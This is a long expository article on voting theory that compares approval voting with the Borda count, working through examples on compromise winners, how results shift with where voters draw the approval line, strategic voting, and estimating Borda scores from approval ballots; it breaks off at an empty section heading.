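In one setting, the only alternative to the selfish options was an equal split that paid everyone 65. Based on their payoffs, voters should all rank this compromise second. It won 96.7 percent of elections under Borda, 74.2 percent under approval voting and 38.9 percent under plurality.

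Another setting added an "efficient" option with a higher total payoff. It paid 90 and 80 to two of the types but only 40 to the third. The payoffs imply these rankings:

| Option | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Borda points from one voter of each type | Approvals with a line at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | third | third | second | 7 | 1 |
| Efficient option | second | second | last | 6 | 2 |

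The equal split, which nobody should rank below third, won 64.8 percent of the Borda elections. The efficient option, which a third of the voters should rank last, won 58.2 percent of the approval elections. The researchers repeated the experiment online with electorates of 30 and 1,200 people and obtained similar results.

Many participants voted strategically, so the percentages don't isolate the effect of the counting rules. The rankings alone would still give the two methods different winners if everyone approved two options, but the equal split would win under both if everyone approved three. Whether approval voting favours compromises more than Borda depends on the kind of compromise and on where voters draw the line for approval.

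### Does approval voting elect the lowest common denominator?

Critics of approval voting worry that a bland candidate might win by offending the fewest people, without anyone wanting that candidate very much. Brams and Sanver accept that this can happen and give an extreme example, in which eight voters each approve three of four candidates. Three vote abc|d, three vote dac|b and two vote bdc|a. All eight approve c, while a has six approvals and b and d have five each. Yet c comes last in the Borda count, with 8 points against 15 for a, 13 for d and 12 for b, because every voter prefers two other candidates. However, c is a weak example of a compromise, since each voter approves all but one of the candidates.

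Brams and Fishburn (1988), in *Does Approval Voting Elect the Lowest Common Denominator?*, defend approval voting by comparing it with plurality. Two moderate candidates can split the centrist vote under plurality and let in an extremist whom most voters can't stand. Approval voting lets centrists support both moderates, so one of them should win.

Two elections at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers fit this argument. *Approval Voting in Scientific and Engineering Societies* (Brams and Fishburn, 1992) describes how Irwin Feerst, a critic of the institute's leadership, ran for president-elect in 1986 against two board nominees. Under plurality, Feerst won 35 percent of the vote, beat one nominee and came within 242 votes of beating the other. The board then adopted approval voting, and in 1988 Feerst came last of four, with 5,605 members approving everyone except him. The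 field had also changed between the two elections, so the different result can't be attributed entirely to the voting method.

A candidate who beats an extremist may still be merely inoffensive. To test for this, Brams and Fishburn split each candidate's votes by how many people the voter had approved. A merely inoffensive candidate should do well among voters who approve many candidates and badly among those who approve few. In the Mathematical Association of America's five-candidate election of 1987, the winner did better among voters who approved few candidates than among those who approved many.

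| Candidates approved | Voters | Approvals for the winner | Approvals for the strongest rival in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,081 | 848 | 660 |
| 2 | 610 | 276 | 275 |
| 3 | 196 | 122 | 134 |
| 4 | 37 | 21 | 34 |

The winner led comfortably among voters who approved only one candidate but came last of the five among those who approved four. Brams and Fishburn examined 16 elections with more than two candidates. In 12 of them, the winner led among both voters who approved few candidates and voters who approved many. In the other four, the winner was stronger among voters who approved few.

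This is good evidence that bland candidates didn't win these elections, but weaker evidence that approval voting keeps them from winning. In the mathematicians' election, 79 percent of voters approved just one person, so a compromise candidate who was nobody's favourite had little chance. The test also treats a single approval as a sign of intense support, which Brams and Fishburn recognise is imperfect. Someone who approves four candidates out of five may feel very strongly about the fifth.

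#### The majority's objection

FairVote, an American group that campaigns for ranked ballots, raises a different objection. It complains that a candidate who is the first choice of more than half the voters can lose an approval vote to someone who is nobody's first choice. The losing candidate's majority can be very large. *Approval voting reconsidered* (Baharad and Nitzan, 2005) gives an example in which all voters but one prefer a to b and approve both. The last voter approves only b, so b wins by one vote.

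The objection doesn't apply to every compromise. In the ten-voter example, P is the first choice of only four people, and a majority prefers Q to each of its rivals. The problem can also arise with the Borda count. In another of Brams and Sanver's examples, two voters vote acb|d, two vote acd|b and three vote bcd|a. Four of the seven rank a first and nobody ranks c first, but c wins under both methods, beating a by 7 approvals to 4 and by 14 Borda points to 12.

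Defenders of approval voting can reply that a majority can easily protect its favourite. If more than half the voters approve only the proposal they all like best, it wins however the others vote, and everyone in the majority has voted sincerely. A majority has less protection under the Borda count. By Baharad and Nitzan's formulas, when voters rank m proposals honestly, a shared first choice is certain to win only if more than (m − 1)/m of them support it, which with six proposals is more than 83 percent. Supporters who coordinate and rank the rivals insincerely still need more than (2m − 2)/(3m − 2) of the vote, or 62.5 percent. But the majority's strategy under approval voting requires it to know that it is a majority. Voters who fear that their favourite will lose have a reason to approve a second choice as well, and that can be enough to defeat the favourite.

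Whether this counts against approval voting depends on the purpose of the vote. In Levin and Nalebuff's example, a company choosing a new breakfast cereal shouldn't pick the one that every taster ranks second, because people buy the cereal they like best. An elected official or a public project is different, since everyone has to live with the same result.

Brams and Sanver propose a rule that uses both rankings and approvals. If no more than one candidate has majority approval, the candidate with the most approvals wins. If two or more do, the winner is the one who would beat each of the others in that group in a head-to-head majority vote. If there is no such candidate, the one with the most approvals wins. In the election with seven voters, all four candidates have majority approval, so the rule elects a, the majority's favourite, even though a has the fewest approvals. Among the ten voters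 who each approved three proposals, only Q has majority approval, so Q wins.

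## How much depends on where voters draw the approval line?

An approval result can change completely while every ranking stays the same. Saari and Van Newenhizen demonstrate this with 15 voters and three candidates in *The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems* (1988). Saari retells the example as a choice of drink in *Selecting a voting method* (2022). Six voters rank milk first, wine second and beer last. Five rank beer, wine, milk, and four rank wine, beer, milk.

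Wine wins the Borda count with 19 points, against 14 for beer and 12 for milk. Majorities prefer the drinks in the same order. Wine beats beer by 10 votes to 5 and milk by 9 to 6, and beer beats milk by 9 to 6.

Milk, beer or wine can win, depending on where voters draw the approval line. If no voter approves all three drinks or none, every voter approves their first choice, may approve their second and doesn't approve their last. Milk therefore gets exactly 6 approvals, beer gets 5 to 9 and wine gets 4 to 15.

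| Milk voters who also approve wine (of 6) | Beer voters who also approve wine (of 5) | Wine voters who also approve beer (of 4) | Milk | Beer | Wine | Approval order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | milk, beer, wine |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 | beer, milk, wine |
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 7 | beer, wine, milk |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 7 | wine, milk, beer |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 15 | wine, beer, milk |

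The approval order is the reverse of the Borda order if everyone approves only their favourite drink, and the same as the Borda order if everyone approves two. Saari says that all 13 possible orders, including those with ties, can occur, but with exactly 15 voters only 12 can. Milk can't finish first with wine second and beer third, because milk gets 6 approvals and beer gets at least 5, so wine would need a whole number between them. Doubling the number of voters in each group makes this order possible, with 12 approvals for milk, 11 for wine and 10 for beer.

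These orders are far from equally likely. Suppose each voter tosses a coin to decide whether to approve one drink or two. The average approval counts are then exactly half the Borda scores. Of the 32,768 ways the coins can land, wine wins outright in 85 percent and beer in 6 percent, while milk wins outright in only 12 cases. The rest are ties for first place. If each voter instead has only a 12 percent chance of approving a second drink, the share of two-name ballots in the mathematicians' election described earlier, milk wins outright 37 percent of the time and wine only 13 percent.

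### How general is the problem?

Saari and Van Newenhizen call a voting method completely indeterminate if, for some set of rankings, sincere voters can produce every possible strict order of the candidates just by choosing different ways to have their ballots counted. They prove that approval voting is completely indeterminate whenever there are three or more candidates. So is every other method that lets voters choose between genuinely different ways of assigning points.

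Under approval voting, some sets of rankings can produce any order of the candidates, depending on where voters draw the approval line. Suppose there are six voters, one for each possible ranking of A, B and C. If they all approve only their first choice, each candidate gets two approvals. Each candidate is also the second choice of two voters. If both voters who rank A second also approve A, and one of those who rank B second also approves B, then A gets 4 approvals, B gets 3 and C gets 2. Swapping the names gives the other five orders. The same method works with more candidates.

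In that electorate the Borda count is a tie, but indeterminacy can also arise when the voters have a collective preference. Saari and Van Newenhizen prove that all approval orders can be possible even when the Borda count and the majority vote on every pair agree on a single order. The drinks example with doubled groups is one such case.

Such electorates aren't isolated cases, because the property holds under small changes in the proportions of voters with each ranking. Saari and Van Newenhizen suggest, by counting dimensions, that there are very many of them. This is a weaker claim than a probability estimate, which would require an assumption about how rankings and approval lines arise.

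With some sets of rankings, certain candidates can't win wherever voters draw the approval line. *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting* (Brams and Sanver, 2005) gives a test for whether a candidate can win. In this test, voters who rank the candidate last approve only their favourite, and everyone else approves the candidate and all those they like better. No sincere ballots are better for the candidate, so a candidate who loses on these can't win on any sincere ballots. This means x can't win if, for some rival y, more voters rank y first and x last than prefer x to y.

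In one of Brams and Sanver's examples, three voters rank four candidates a, b, c, d, two rank them b, c, a, d, and two rank them d, b, c, a. Candidate d can't win, because three voters rank a first and d last while only two prefer d to a. Candidates a and b can each win outright. Candidate c can at best tie with b, because every voter prefers b to c. They also prove that for any Borda winner, some set of sincere approval ballots puts that candidate first or tied for first.

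Barrot, Gourvès and colleagues (2017), in *Possible Winners in Approval Voting*, study the case where voters' rankings are known but their approval lines are not. They find that it is easy to work out which candidates could win alone, but computationally hard to decide whether a given group of two or more candidates could tie for first.

#### Choosing the rankings as well

A stronger result holds if the rankings aren't fixed in advance. *Voting, the Symmetric Group, and Representation Theory* (Daugherty, Eustis and colleagues, 2007) compares approval voting with any scoring rule that doesn't give every place the same points. With at least three candidates, one can choose how far above or below average each candidate's approval count should be, and separately choose the same for each candidate's score under the other rule. If each set of differences consists of rational numbers that sum to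 zero, infinitely many combinations of rankings and approval lines produce both results exactly.

The theorem permits fractional and even negative numbers of voters. One can remove the negative numbers by adding the same number of voters to every possible combination of ranking and approval line, which changes no margins. One can then multiply all the numbers of voters by a whole number to clear the fractions, which enlarges every margin by the same factor. So with real voters, one can choose the two orders and the relative sizes of all the margins, but not always the exact margins.

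The proof divides the voters into groups that draw the approval line in different places. One group produces the desired approval result. Another gives every candidate the same number of approvals, but its rankings produce whatever positional scores are still needed. With 18 voters, this method can produce an approval order that reverses the Borda order.

| Voters | Ranking | Approve |
|---|---|---|
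| 5 | A, B, C | A and B |
| 5 | A, C, B | A and C |
| 5 | B, C, A | B and C |
| 2 | C, B, A | C |
| 1 | B, C, A | B |

The Borda scores are 20 for A, 19 for B and 15 for C, and the approval counts are 10 for A, 11 for B and 12 for C. The first 15 voters give each candidate 10 approvals, so the last three voters decide the approval vote.

### A flaw, or responsiveness?

Saari and Van Newenhizen at first expected approval voting to improve on most other methods, but they concluded that its indeterminacy was serious enough to disqualify it as a reform. The voters in their examples all vote honestly and keep the same rankings, so the two attribute the shifting results to the method. Saari has since compared approval voting to an exam in which students decide how to grade their own answers.

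Brams, Fishburn and Merrill (1988), in *The responsiveness of approval voting*, accept that the results can vary but regard this as a virtue. Voters who rank the candidates identically may differ in how strongly they prefer one to another. Approval voting lets them act on those differences, which Brams and his coauthors think leads to better social choices. Brams and Sanver similarly argue for letting the result reflect which candidates voters find acceptable, because rankings don't include this information.

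The critics must assume that rankings contain everything that should count. If they do, two electorates with the same rankings should get the same result, and differences in where voters draw the line are noise. Saari's exam analogy depends on the same assumption, since the ranking corresponds to the finished answer and the line to a grading decision. The defenders must assume that the lines carry extra information that should affect the result, and that they mean roughly the same thing to different voters. Two people with the same opinions may cast different ballots if one approves whatever they would enjoy and the other approves whatever they could tolerate.

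Both premises are plausible in some settings. If the six milk voters don't drink alcohol, a host would want to know that but couldn't learn it from their rankings. If they approve only milk because they misread the instructions, the host would do better to look at the rankings.

The defenders' two arguments also partly conflict. A new poll should often change where a voter draws the line if the voter places it for maximum effect, but not if it marks what the voter finds acceptable. Evidence that lines follow the polls would therefore support the view that approval voting responds to the strength of preferences, but undermine the idea that an approval count measures acceptability.

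### Why lines go with rankings

Voters affect the approval gap between two proposals only if they approve one and not the other. Suppose 60 voters rank the library first, the park second and the pool last, and 40 rank the park first, the library second and the pool last. The library wins the Borda count by 160 points to 140. If everyone approves only their favourite, it also wins the approval vote, by 60 to 40. But if 30 of the library's supporters also approve the park and everyone else still approves only their favourite, the park wins by 70 to 60.

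The library has three supporters for every two of the park's, so it stays ahead as long as the share of its supporters who approve only the library is more than two-thirds of the share of park supporters who approve only the park. If where voters draw the approval line doesn't depend on how they rank the proposals, as in the size-independent model, the two shares are equal and the library stays ahead. The order reverses only if library supporters are considerably more willing to approve the park than park supporters are to approve the library.

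Camps can differ in this way because they have different standards. Suppose again that the milk voters don't drink alcohol, while the beer and wine voters are happy with either drink. Milk gets 6 approvals, and beer and wine tie at 9. Wine led beer by five Borda points only because the six milk voters all prefer wine to beer, but they approve neither. If just one beer voter approves only beer, beer wins.

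Camps can also draw the line differently because one sees its second choice as an ally and the other doesn't. Brams and Sanver use an example from the economist Hervé Moulin where this changes the winner. Six voters rank three candidates a, b, c, four rank them b, a, c, four rank them b, c, a, and three rank them c, a, b. Candidate b beats a whether everyone approves one candidate (8 to 6) or two (14 to 13). Yet a is the Condorcet winner, and wins the approval vote if the four b, a, c voters and the three c, a, b voters approve their top two and everyone else approves only their favourite. Candidate a then has 13 approvals, b has 8 and c has 3.

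### Drawing the line at the expected leader

Voters who care only about who wins have a simple way to choose a line if they know roughly how the candidates stand. *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate* (Laslier, 2006) shows that these voters do best to approve everyone they prefer to the expected winner and nobody they like less. They should also approve the expected winner if they prefer that candidate to the expected runner-up. *The Leader Rule* (Laslier, 2009) later gave this strategy its name.

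The reasoning depends on ties, since one ballot matters only when the top candidates are within a vote of each other. Laslier assumes a very large electorate and a tiny, independent chance that any given vote goes unrecorded. Under these assumptions, a trailing candidate's most likely close race is against the leader, and the leader's is against the runner-up. A voter therefore only has to decide which side to take in each of these races, and the resulting ballot is always sincere.

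Suppose each of the 15 voters in the drinks example stands for a thousand people. Under the rule, the drinks they approve depend on what they expect. The counts below are in thousands.

| Expected winner, runner-up | Milk voters approve | Beer voters approve | Wine voters approve | Milk | Beer | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| milk, beer | milk | beer, wine | wine, beer | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| beer, wine | milk, wine | beer | wine | 6 | 5 | 10 |
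| wine, beer | milk, wine | beer | wine | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| wine, milk | milk | beer, wine | wine | 6 | 5 | 9 |

A poll of first choices would put milk ahead of beer and lead to the tie in the top row. If a new poll then showed either beer or wine slightly ahead of the other, wine would win the next vote easily, with milk second. Voters who expect that order will produce it again, so the approval counts settle at 9 for wine, 6 for milk and 5 for beer. This fits Laslier's general result that a Condorcet winner, if there is one, wins once voters' expectations match the results.

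Drawing the approval line strategically can both hide and create reversals here. If all the voters would honestly approve one drink, the approval order reverses all three pairs in the Borda order, but strategic voting leaves only milk ahead of beer reversed. If they would all honestly approve two drinks, there are no reversals until strategic voting puts milk ahead of beer. The voters' preferences and final ballots are the same in both cases.

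Strategic voting also narrows the range of results that are likely to last. Brams and Sanver prove that if a proposal wins outright on sincere ballots, and no group of voters could change their ballots to get a result they all prefer, then that proposal is a Condorcet winner. Milk's victory fails this test because the five beer voters could add wine to their ballots and elect it, which they prefer to milk.

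Voters who can't coordinate may still get a bad result. In another of Brams and Sanver's examples, three of seven voters rank the same candidate first, while the other four rank that candidate last and each have a different favourite. If everyone approves only their first choice, the candidate wins with three approvals, and none of the four can prevent it alone.

The 1988 dispute is partly about whether moving the approval line counts as manipulation. Saari and Van Newenhizen argue that voters have no need to misrepresent anything when approval voting itself lets them manipulate it. In their comment on that paper, Brams and colleagues count it as a virtue that the method removes voters' incentive to misrepresent their preferences. The political scientist Richard Niemi, whom Laslier quotes, complained in 1984 that the choice among sincere ballots "almost begs the voter to think and behave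 strategically". Lehtinen, who studies how strategic behaviour under approval voting affects welfare, distinguishes such behaviour, which is not rare, from insincere voting.

### Ranking a rival last

Under the Borda count, a voter with a strict ranking can act strategically only by submitting a false one. Teplova and Ianovski (2022), in *Comparing the Manipulability of Approval Voting and Borda*, describe a false ranking that, under any scoring rule, gets the voter a better result whenever some false ranking can. The voter puts the candidates they prefer to the current winner at the top, with the strongest of them first, and ranks everyone else below them from weakest to strongest.

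The park's 40 supporters could use the same tactic as a group. If they rank honestly, they put the library second and it beats the park by 160 points to 140. If they all move the library below the pool, it drops to 120 points and the park wins, though 21 of them would be enough to change the result.

If all 100 voters approve only their favourite, the library beats the park in both the approval count and the honest Borda count, and the false rankings make the two counts disagree. But if 30 of the library's supporters also approve the park, the park leads in approvals by 70 to 60. The honest Borda count still favours the library, so the two counts disagree, and the false rankings hide this by putting the park ahead of the library in both.

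An analyst could not tell from the ballots that anything is wrong, because each voter's approvals are consistent with their ranking. For example, a park supporter who approves only the park and ranks the park first, the pool second and the library third has cast compatible ballots.

The tactic can backfire. If the five beer voters move wine to last place, wine drops from 19 Borda points to 14, level with beer, but milk, the drink they like least, rises from 12 to 17 and wins. To avoid this, they would need a good estimate of how the others will vote and some control over how many of their own group use the tactic.

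Researchers disagree about which method is easier to manipulate. Saari's *Susceptibility to manipulation* finds that, with three candidates, the Borda count is the least open to manipulation by small groups, and that approval voting does poorly. Brams and Fishburn call the Borda count the most manipulable of the methods they compare, which include approval voting. Saari's paper also shows that a suitable choice of measure and assumptions can justify any voting method, which is a reason for caution about both conclusions.

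## Can approval ballots alone reveal the Borda ranking?

An organisation that has held an approval vote can't tell from the ballots alone how a Borda count would have come out, because most of the ballots are compatible with several rankings. This is the reverse of the drinks example, where the rankings stayed fixed and the approval lines moved.

In the town's vote, two voters approved the library and the park, one approved only the library, and two approved the park and the pool. Each ballot fits two rankings, so there are 32 combinations of rankings. The park, which won the approval vote, also wins the Borda count outright in 23 of them. The library wins outright in 4, including the combination the voters actually hold, and the other 5 end in a tie for first. Someone who saw only the approval ballots couldn't tell which combination was the real one.

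### The approval winner could always have won

Terzopoulou and colleagues prove that, for any set of approval ballots and any proposal with the most approvals, at least one set of compatible rankings makes that proposal a Borda winner and keeps every proposal with fewer approvals from winning. If only one proposal has the most approvals, it wins the Borda count outright under those rankings. In the town, 23 of the combinations favour the approval winner.

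Approval ballots alone can therefore never prove that a Borda count would have chosen a different winner. Proving that also requires some evidence about how voters ranked the proposals.

Ranking the approval winner, a, as high as each ballot allows doesn't always make it a Borda winner, because the order of the other proposals also matters. Under this approach, voters who approve a rank it first, and the others rank it directly below the proposals they approve. Suppose one voter approves only a and another approves b, c and d, so that all four proposals tie with one approval each. Proposal a gets 3 Borda points from the first voter and 0 from the second, however they order the other proposals. If both voters rank the others in the order b, c, d, then b gets 2 + 3 = 5 points and wins. If the second voter reverses that order, all four proposals tie at 3 points and a is a Borda winner.

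The failure also occurs without a tie in approvals. Suppose three voters approve only a and two approve b, c and d, so a leads by 3 approvals to 2. If every voter ranks b above c and c above d, b wins the Borda count with 12 points to a's 9. For a to win, the voters have to spread their support among its rivals. Plurality is the only positional scoring rule under which the order of the rivals never matters.

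The proof constructs a suitable spread by adding the proposals one at a time. It starts with *a* and one other proposal, and each voter ranks *a* as high as their approval ballot allows. Voters who approve a newly added proposal but not *a* rank it as low as they can, directly above *a*. All other voters rank it as high as they can below *a*. Terzopoulou and colleagues illustrate this with four voters, who approve *a* alone; *a* and *b*; *b* and *c*; and *d* alone.

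| Approves | Ranking of a and b | After adding c | After adding d |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a, b | a, c, b | a, d, c, b |
| a and b | a, b | a, b, c | a, b, d, c |
| b and c | b, a | b, c, a | b, c, a, d |
| d | a, b | a, c, b | d, a, c, b |

The final Borda scores are 9 for a, 6 for d, 5 for b and 4 for c.

The newcomer can't overtake *a*. Each voter who approves the newcomer but not *a* puts the newcomer exactly one point ahead. Each voter who approves *a* but not the newcomer puts *a* at least one point ahead, and there are at least as many of these voters because *a* has the most approvals. Voters who approve both or neither rank *a* higher.

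The earlier rivals can't overtake proposal a either. Adding a new proposal changes the Borda gap between a and an earlier rival only on ballots that rank the new proposal between them. This widens a's lead by one point for every voter who approves a but not the rival. It narrows the lead by at most one point for every voter who approves the rival but not a, and no other voter narrows it. Since a has at least as many approvals as the rival, its lead never shrinks overall.

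This theorem covers only the winner. In the example, d beats b in the Borda count although b has two approvals and d has one. The two-copy method described earlier, in which one copy of each ballot breaks ties alphabetically and the other in reverse, can match the whole order. So if the approval ballots in an election come in identical pairs, we can't prove from them that the Borda count reverses the approval order of any two proposals.

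Approval ballots alone can prove that the approval and Borda results differ in which proposals tie for first. If the only voter approves all three proposals, all three tie for first on approvals, but any strict ranking by that voter produces a single Borda winner.

### Rules that pass and rules that fail

The theorem requires only one favourable set of rankings, but it fails for every rule that gives one point to each of the top K places, with K at least 2. Suppose three voters approve only x and two approve y and z, so x wins the approval vote by 3 to 2. If each voter gives one point to each of their top two, the three who approve only x must also give a point to y or z, which they don't approve. Then x gets 3 points and y and z share the other 7, so one of them gets at least 4 and beats x.

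Under the Borda count, x gets 6 points and its two rivals share 9. Some rankings consistent with the approval ballots split those 9 points 5 to 4, in which case x wins. We can therefore tell from the ballots that the winner would change if every voter approved exactly their top two proposals, but not whether it would change under a Borda count.

Suppose there are three proposals, and a first place is worth 1 point, a second place s points and a last place nothing. One voter approves only x and another approves only y and z, so all three tie with one approval each. If both voters rank the proposals they approve above the rest, x gets 1 point, and y and z get 1 + 2s between them. When s is more than ½, y and z average more than x, so x can't win. When s is less than ½, they average less than x, so all three can't tie on points, even with extra copies of the ballots. Only s = ½, the Borda count,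 avoids both problems.

Terzopoulou and colleagues show that no ranking rule always chooses the approval winner, whichever compatible rankings the voters submit, though such a rule would be more useful. Their proof needs only two voters. One ranks x first and y second, and the other does the reverse. If the first voter approves only x and the second approves both, x wins the approval vote by 2 to 1. If the first approves both and the second approves only y, y wins by 2 to 1. The rankings are the same in both cases, so any ranking rule must give the same result in both and miss the approval winner in at least one. The Borda count declares a tie between x and y.

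### When approval ballots do settle the matter

Approval ballots can sometimes prove that the two methods agree. For each ballot, one can work out the worst Borda result for x against y that the approvals allow. With m proposals and k approvals on the ballot, the results are these:

| The voter approves | Smallest possible Borda lead of x over y |
|---|---|
| x but not y | 1 |
| both | −(k − 1) |
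| neither | −(m − k − 1) |
| y but not x | −(m − 1) |

All these worst cases can happen at once, so x is certain to beat y exactly when the numbers from all ballots add up to more than zero. If x passes this test against every rival, it must win the Borda count.

Few contests are that lopsided. Suppose ten voters each approve one of three proposals. If seven approve the library and three approve the park, the library's lead over the park is at least 7 − 6 = 1 point, so the library must win. If the split is six to four, the park could win. In the town's vote, the park isn't certain to rank above the pool, even though everyone who approves the pool also approves the park. If every voter's ranking is the worst possible for the park, the pool finishes one point ahead.

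Working out whether a particular proposal could win can be much harder, because a ranking that helps it against one rival may help another rival beat it. *The Complexity of the Possible Winner Problem over Partitioned Preferences* (2018) covers elections in which voters sort the candidates into ordered groups without ranking them within a group. The problem is NP-complete for any scoring rule with at least four different point values, which includes Borda with four or more candidates, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This result allows any number of groups, so some cases may be easier with approval ballots, which have only two.

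### Estimating the Borda scores

Estimating Borda scores from approval ballots requires an assumption about voters' rankings. The size-independent model is enough; Regenwetter and Tsetlin showed that an approval vote mimics a positional rule under this model.

Under this model, if 40 percent of the voters who approve k proposals approve x, then 40 percent of the whole electorate rank x in their top k. Adding these shares for k = 1 up to m − 1 gives the Borda score of x per voter. Regenwetter and Grofman write this as a sum over sets. For each set of proposals that includes x, take the number of ballots approving exactly that set and divide it by the number of ballots of the same size. The total is the estimated Borda score of x per voter. (Their formula also includes the set of all m proposals, which adds 1 to every score and doesn't affect the order. The figures below leave it out.)

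Regenwetter and Grofman apply the formula to the Mathematical Association of America's election with three candidates, c, d and e. Of the 3,317 one-name ballots, 1,257 were for c, 626 for d and 1,434 for e. Of the 469 two-name ballots, 68 were for c and d, 260 for c and e, and 141 for d and e. Another 30 voters approved all three candidates, and 224 approved none.

| Candidate | Approvals | Share of one-name ballots | Share of two-name ballots that include the candidate | Estimated Borda score per voter |
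|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | 1,865 | 0.432 | 0.855 | 1.287 |
| c | 1,615 | 0.379 | 0.699 | 1.078 |
| d | 865 | 0.189 | 0.446 | 0.635 |

The estimated Borda order is the same as the approval order. The two could have differed, because the calculations weight the ballots differently. The approval count gives an approval the same weight on a one-name ballot as on a two-name ballot. In the Borda estimate, the 469 two-name ballots together have as much weight as the 3,317 one-name ballots, so each two-name ballot counts about seven times as much as a one-name ballot.

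Even so, chance is unlikely to explain e's lead over c. If the ballots were a random sample from a larger electorate, the lead of 0.209 would be about six times its standard error. The assumption about who casts two-name ballots is a greater source of doubt.

The model gives the share of voters who put each candidate in each place, but not the share who hold each full ranking. For instance, 37.9 percent rank c first and 69.9 percent rank c first or second, so 32.0 percent rank c second. Several mixtures of rankings fit these shares. The share of voters with the ranking c, d, e could be anything from 0 to 14.5 percent, and the shares of the other five rankings depend on it. If it is above 2.4 percent, a majority prefers e to c and e is the Condorcet winner; if it is below, c is the Condorcet winner. The estimated Borda scores are the same in every case because they depend only on how many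 voters put each candidate in each place.

Regenwetter and Grofman apply the method to further elections in a companion paper, *Approval Voting, Borda Winners, and Condorcet Winners*.

### An estimate that reverses the approval result

Regenwetter, Grofman and Marley (2002), in *On the model dependence of majority preference relations*, give an invented example with 65 ballots and three candidates. Twenty voters approve only A, ten only B and ten only C. One approves A and B, four approve A and C, five approve B and C, five approve all three and ten approve nobody. Their paper is about majority preferences, but the example also applies to the Borda count.

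| Candidate | Approvals | Share of one-name ballots | Share of two-name ballots that include the candidate | Estimated Borda score per voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| C | 24 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| B | 21 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

A wins the approval vote comfortably, but C has the highest estimated Borda score. The shares in each place explain why.

| Candidate | First | Second | Last |
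|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| B | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| C | 25% | 65% | 10% |

Half the voters rank A first and the other half rank it last, while 90 percent rank C first or second. So here the approval vote favours A, the divisive option, and the Borda count favours C, which few voters dislike.

Only one mixture of rankings fits these shares, because nobody ranks A second. In a group of 20 voters, eight would rank the candidates ACB from first to last, two ABC, five BCA and five CBA. In head-to-head votes, A ties with both B and C, and C beats B by 13 to 7.

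A wins the approval vote because four-fifths of the voters who approve one or two candidates approve only one, so the result is close to a count of first choices, in which A leads C by two to one. With the same rankings, C would win the approval vote if ballots approving two candidates made up more than about 38 percent of the total instead of 20 percent.

The estimate depends heavily on the only ten people who approved two candidates, because each of them has four times the weight of someone who approved one. If two of the five voters who approved B and C had approved A and C instead, A's estimated score would rise to 1.20, ahead of C's 1.15.

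### Why the choice of model matters

Regenwetter and colleagues compare the size-independent model with one in which voters are indifferent among the candidates they approve and among those they don't. These are the dichotomous preferences discussed earlier, so the Borda order must match the approval order. If tied candidates share their points equally, the Borda scores per voter for the 65 ballots are 1.12 for A, 0.98 for C and 0.91 for B. A is also the Condorcet winner under this model, whereas there is none under the size-independent model.

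The two models differ in how they fill in the preferences that the ballots omit. If the 20 voters who approve only A are indifferent between B and C, they give each half a point, which produces the same totals as if ten put B second and ten put C second. The size-independent model instead infers second choices from the rankings behind the two-name ballots. It implies that 16 of the 20 put C second, as do all ten voters who approve only B, and that all ten who approve only C put B second. These inferred second choices put C ahead.

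If we assume only that voters' rankings are compatible with their ballots, A could beat C by as many as 71 Borda points over the 65 voters, or lose by up to 53. Assuming indifference, A leads by 9 points, while under the size-independent model C leads by almost 10. Both estimates are near the middle of this very wide range.

Approval ballots can't test the model with ties, since any set of ballots fits it. If an analyst assumes this model and finds that the two methods agree, the agreement comes from the assumption. Some sets of ballots contradict the size-independent model, so it can be tested.

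In the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' 1988 election, the number of candidates a voter approved clearly depended on the voter's ranking. According to the ballot counts in Brams and Fishburn, Irwin Feerst got 22.8 percent of the one-name ballots, but was on only 18.2 percent of the two-name ballots and 6.3 percent of the three-name ballots. Under the model, these shares can't fall as the number of names rises, because everyone who ranks a candidate first also ranks that candidate in their top two and top three. The formula gives Feerst 0.47 Borda points per voter, but a candidate whom 22.8 percent of voters rank first out of four must have at least 0.68. Feerst's supporters mostly approved nobody else, while many of the other members approved everyone but him.

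Ballots can also pass the test when the model is wrong. In 1985 the Institute of Management Sciences sent its members an experimental approval ballot along with the official plurality ballot, and 85 percent of those who voted returned the approval ballot. Regenwetter and colleagues list the approval ballots for a contest between A, B and C, and Brams and Fishburn give the official result. Together, these sources let us compare the model's estimate of first choices with members' votes when they could name only one person.

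| Candidate | First choices estimated from one-name approval ballots | Official plurality vote |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| B | 49.6% | 45.2% |
| C | 41.1% | 45.7% |

Although the approval ballots satisfy the model's conditions, the estimate puts B well ahead of C, who won the official vote by 8 votes. Brams and Fishburn report that members who didn't return the approval ballot voted much like the others on the official ballot, so their absence probably doesn't explain the gap. A better explanation is that C's supporters were more willing to approve B than B's supporters were to approve C. C's supporters would then have been less likely to cast one-name ballots, so those ballots would understate how many voters ranked C first.

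The error changes the estimated Borda scores but not their order. The estimate from approval ballots alone gives B 1.35 points per voter, C 1.17 and A 0.48. If the official first-choice shares replace the estimated ones, B's lead over C falls by about half, with B at 1.31 and C at 1.21. The top-two shares still come from the approval ballots and may also be wrong.

Regenwetter and colleagues advise researchers to check whether their conclusions hold under a different model, illustrating this with surveys in which Americans rated presidential candidates from 0 to 100. To derive a majority order from these ratings, researchers must decide how large a gap between two ratings counts as a real preference. In the 1968 and 1992 surveys, the majority order stayed the same for practically any cutoff. In 1980, Carter finished ahead of Reagan if the cutoff was 30 points or less, but behind him if it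 was higher. Approval ballots contain less information than these ratings, so a Borda order estimated from them needs at least as much checking.

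## How often do the two methods disagree in real votes?

In most votes that allow a comparison, the two methods produce the same winner, with a few reversals lower in the ranking. The winners differed in two small elections, both extremely close. Some of this evidence comes from studies that collected a ranking and an approval ballot from the same voters. The rest comes from studies that estimated Borda scores from approval ballots alone, and it is much weaker because estimating the scores this way makes agreement more likely.

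### Estimates from approval ballots

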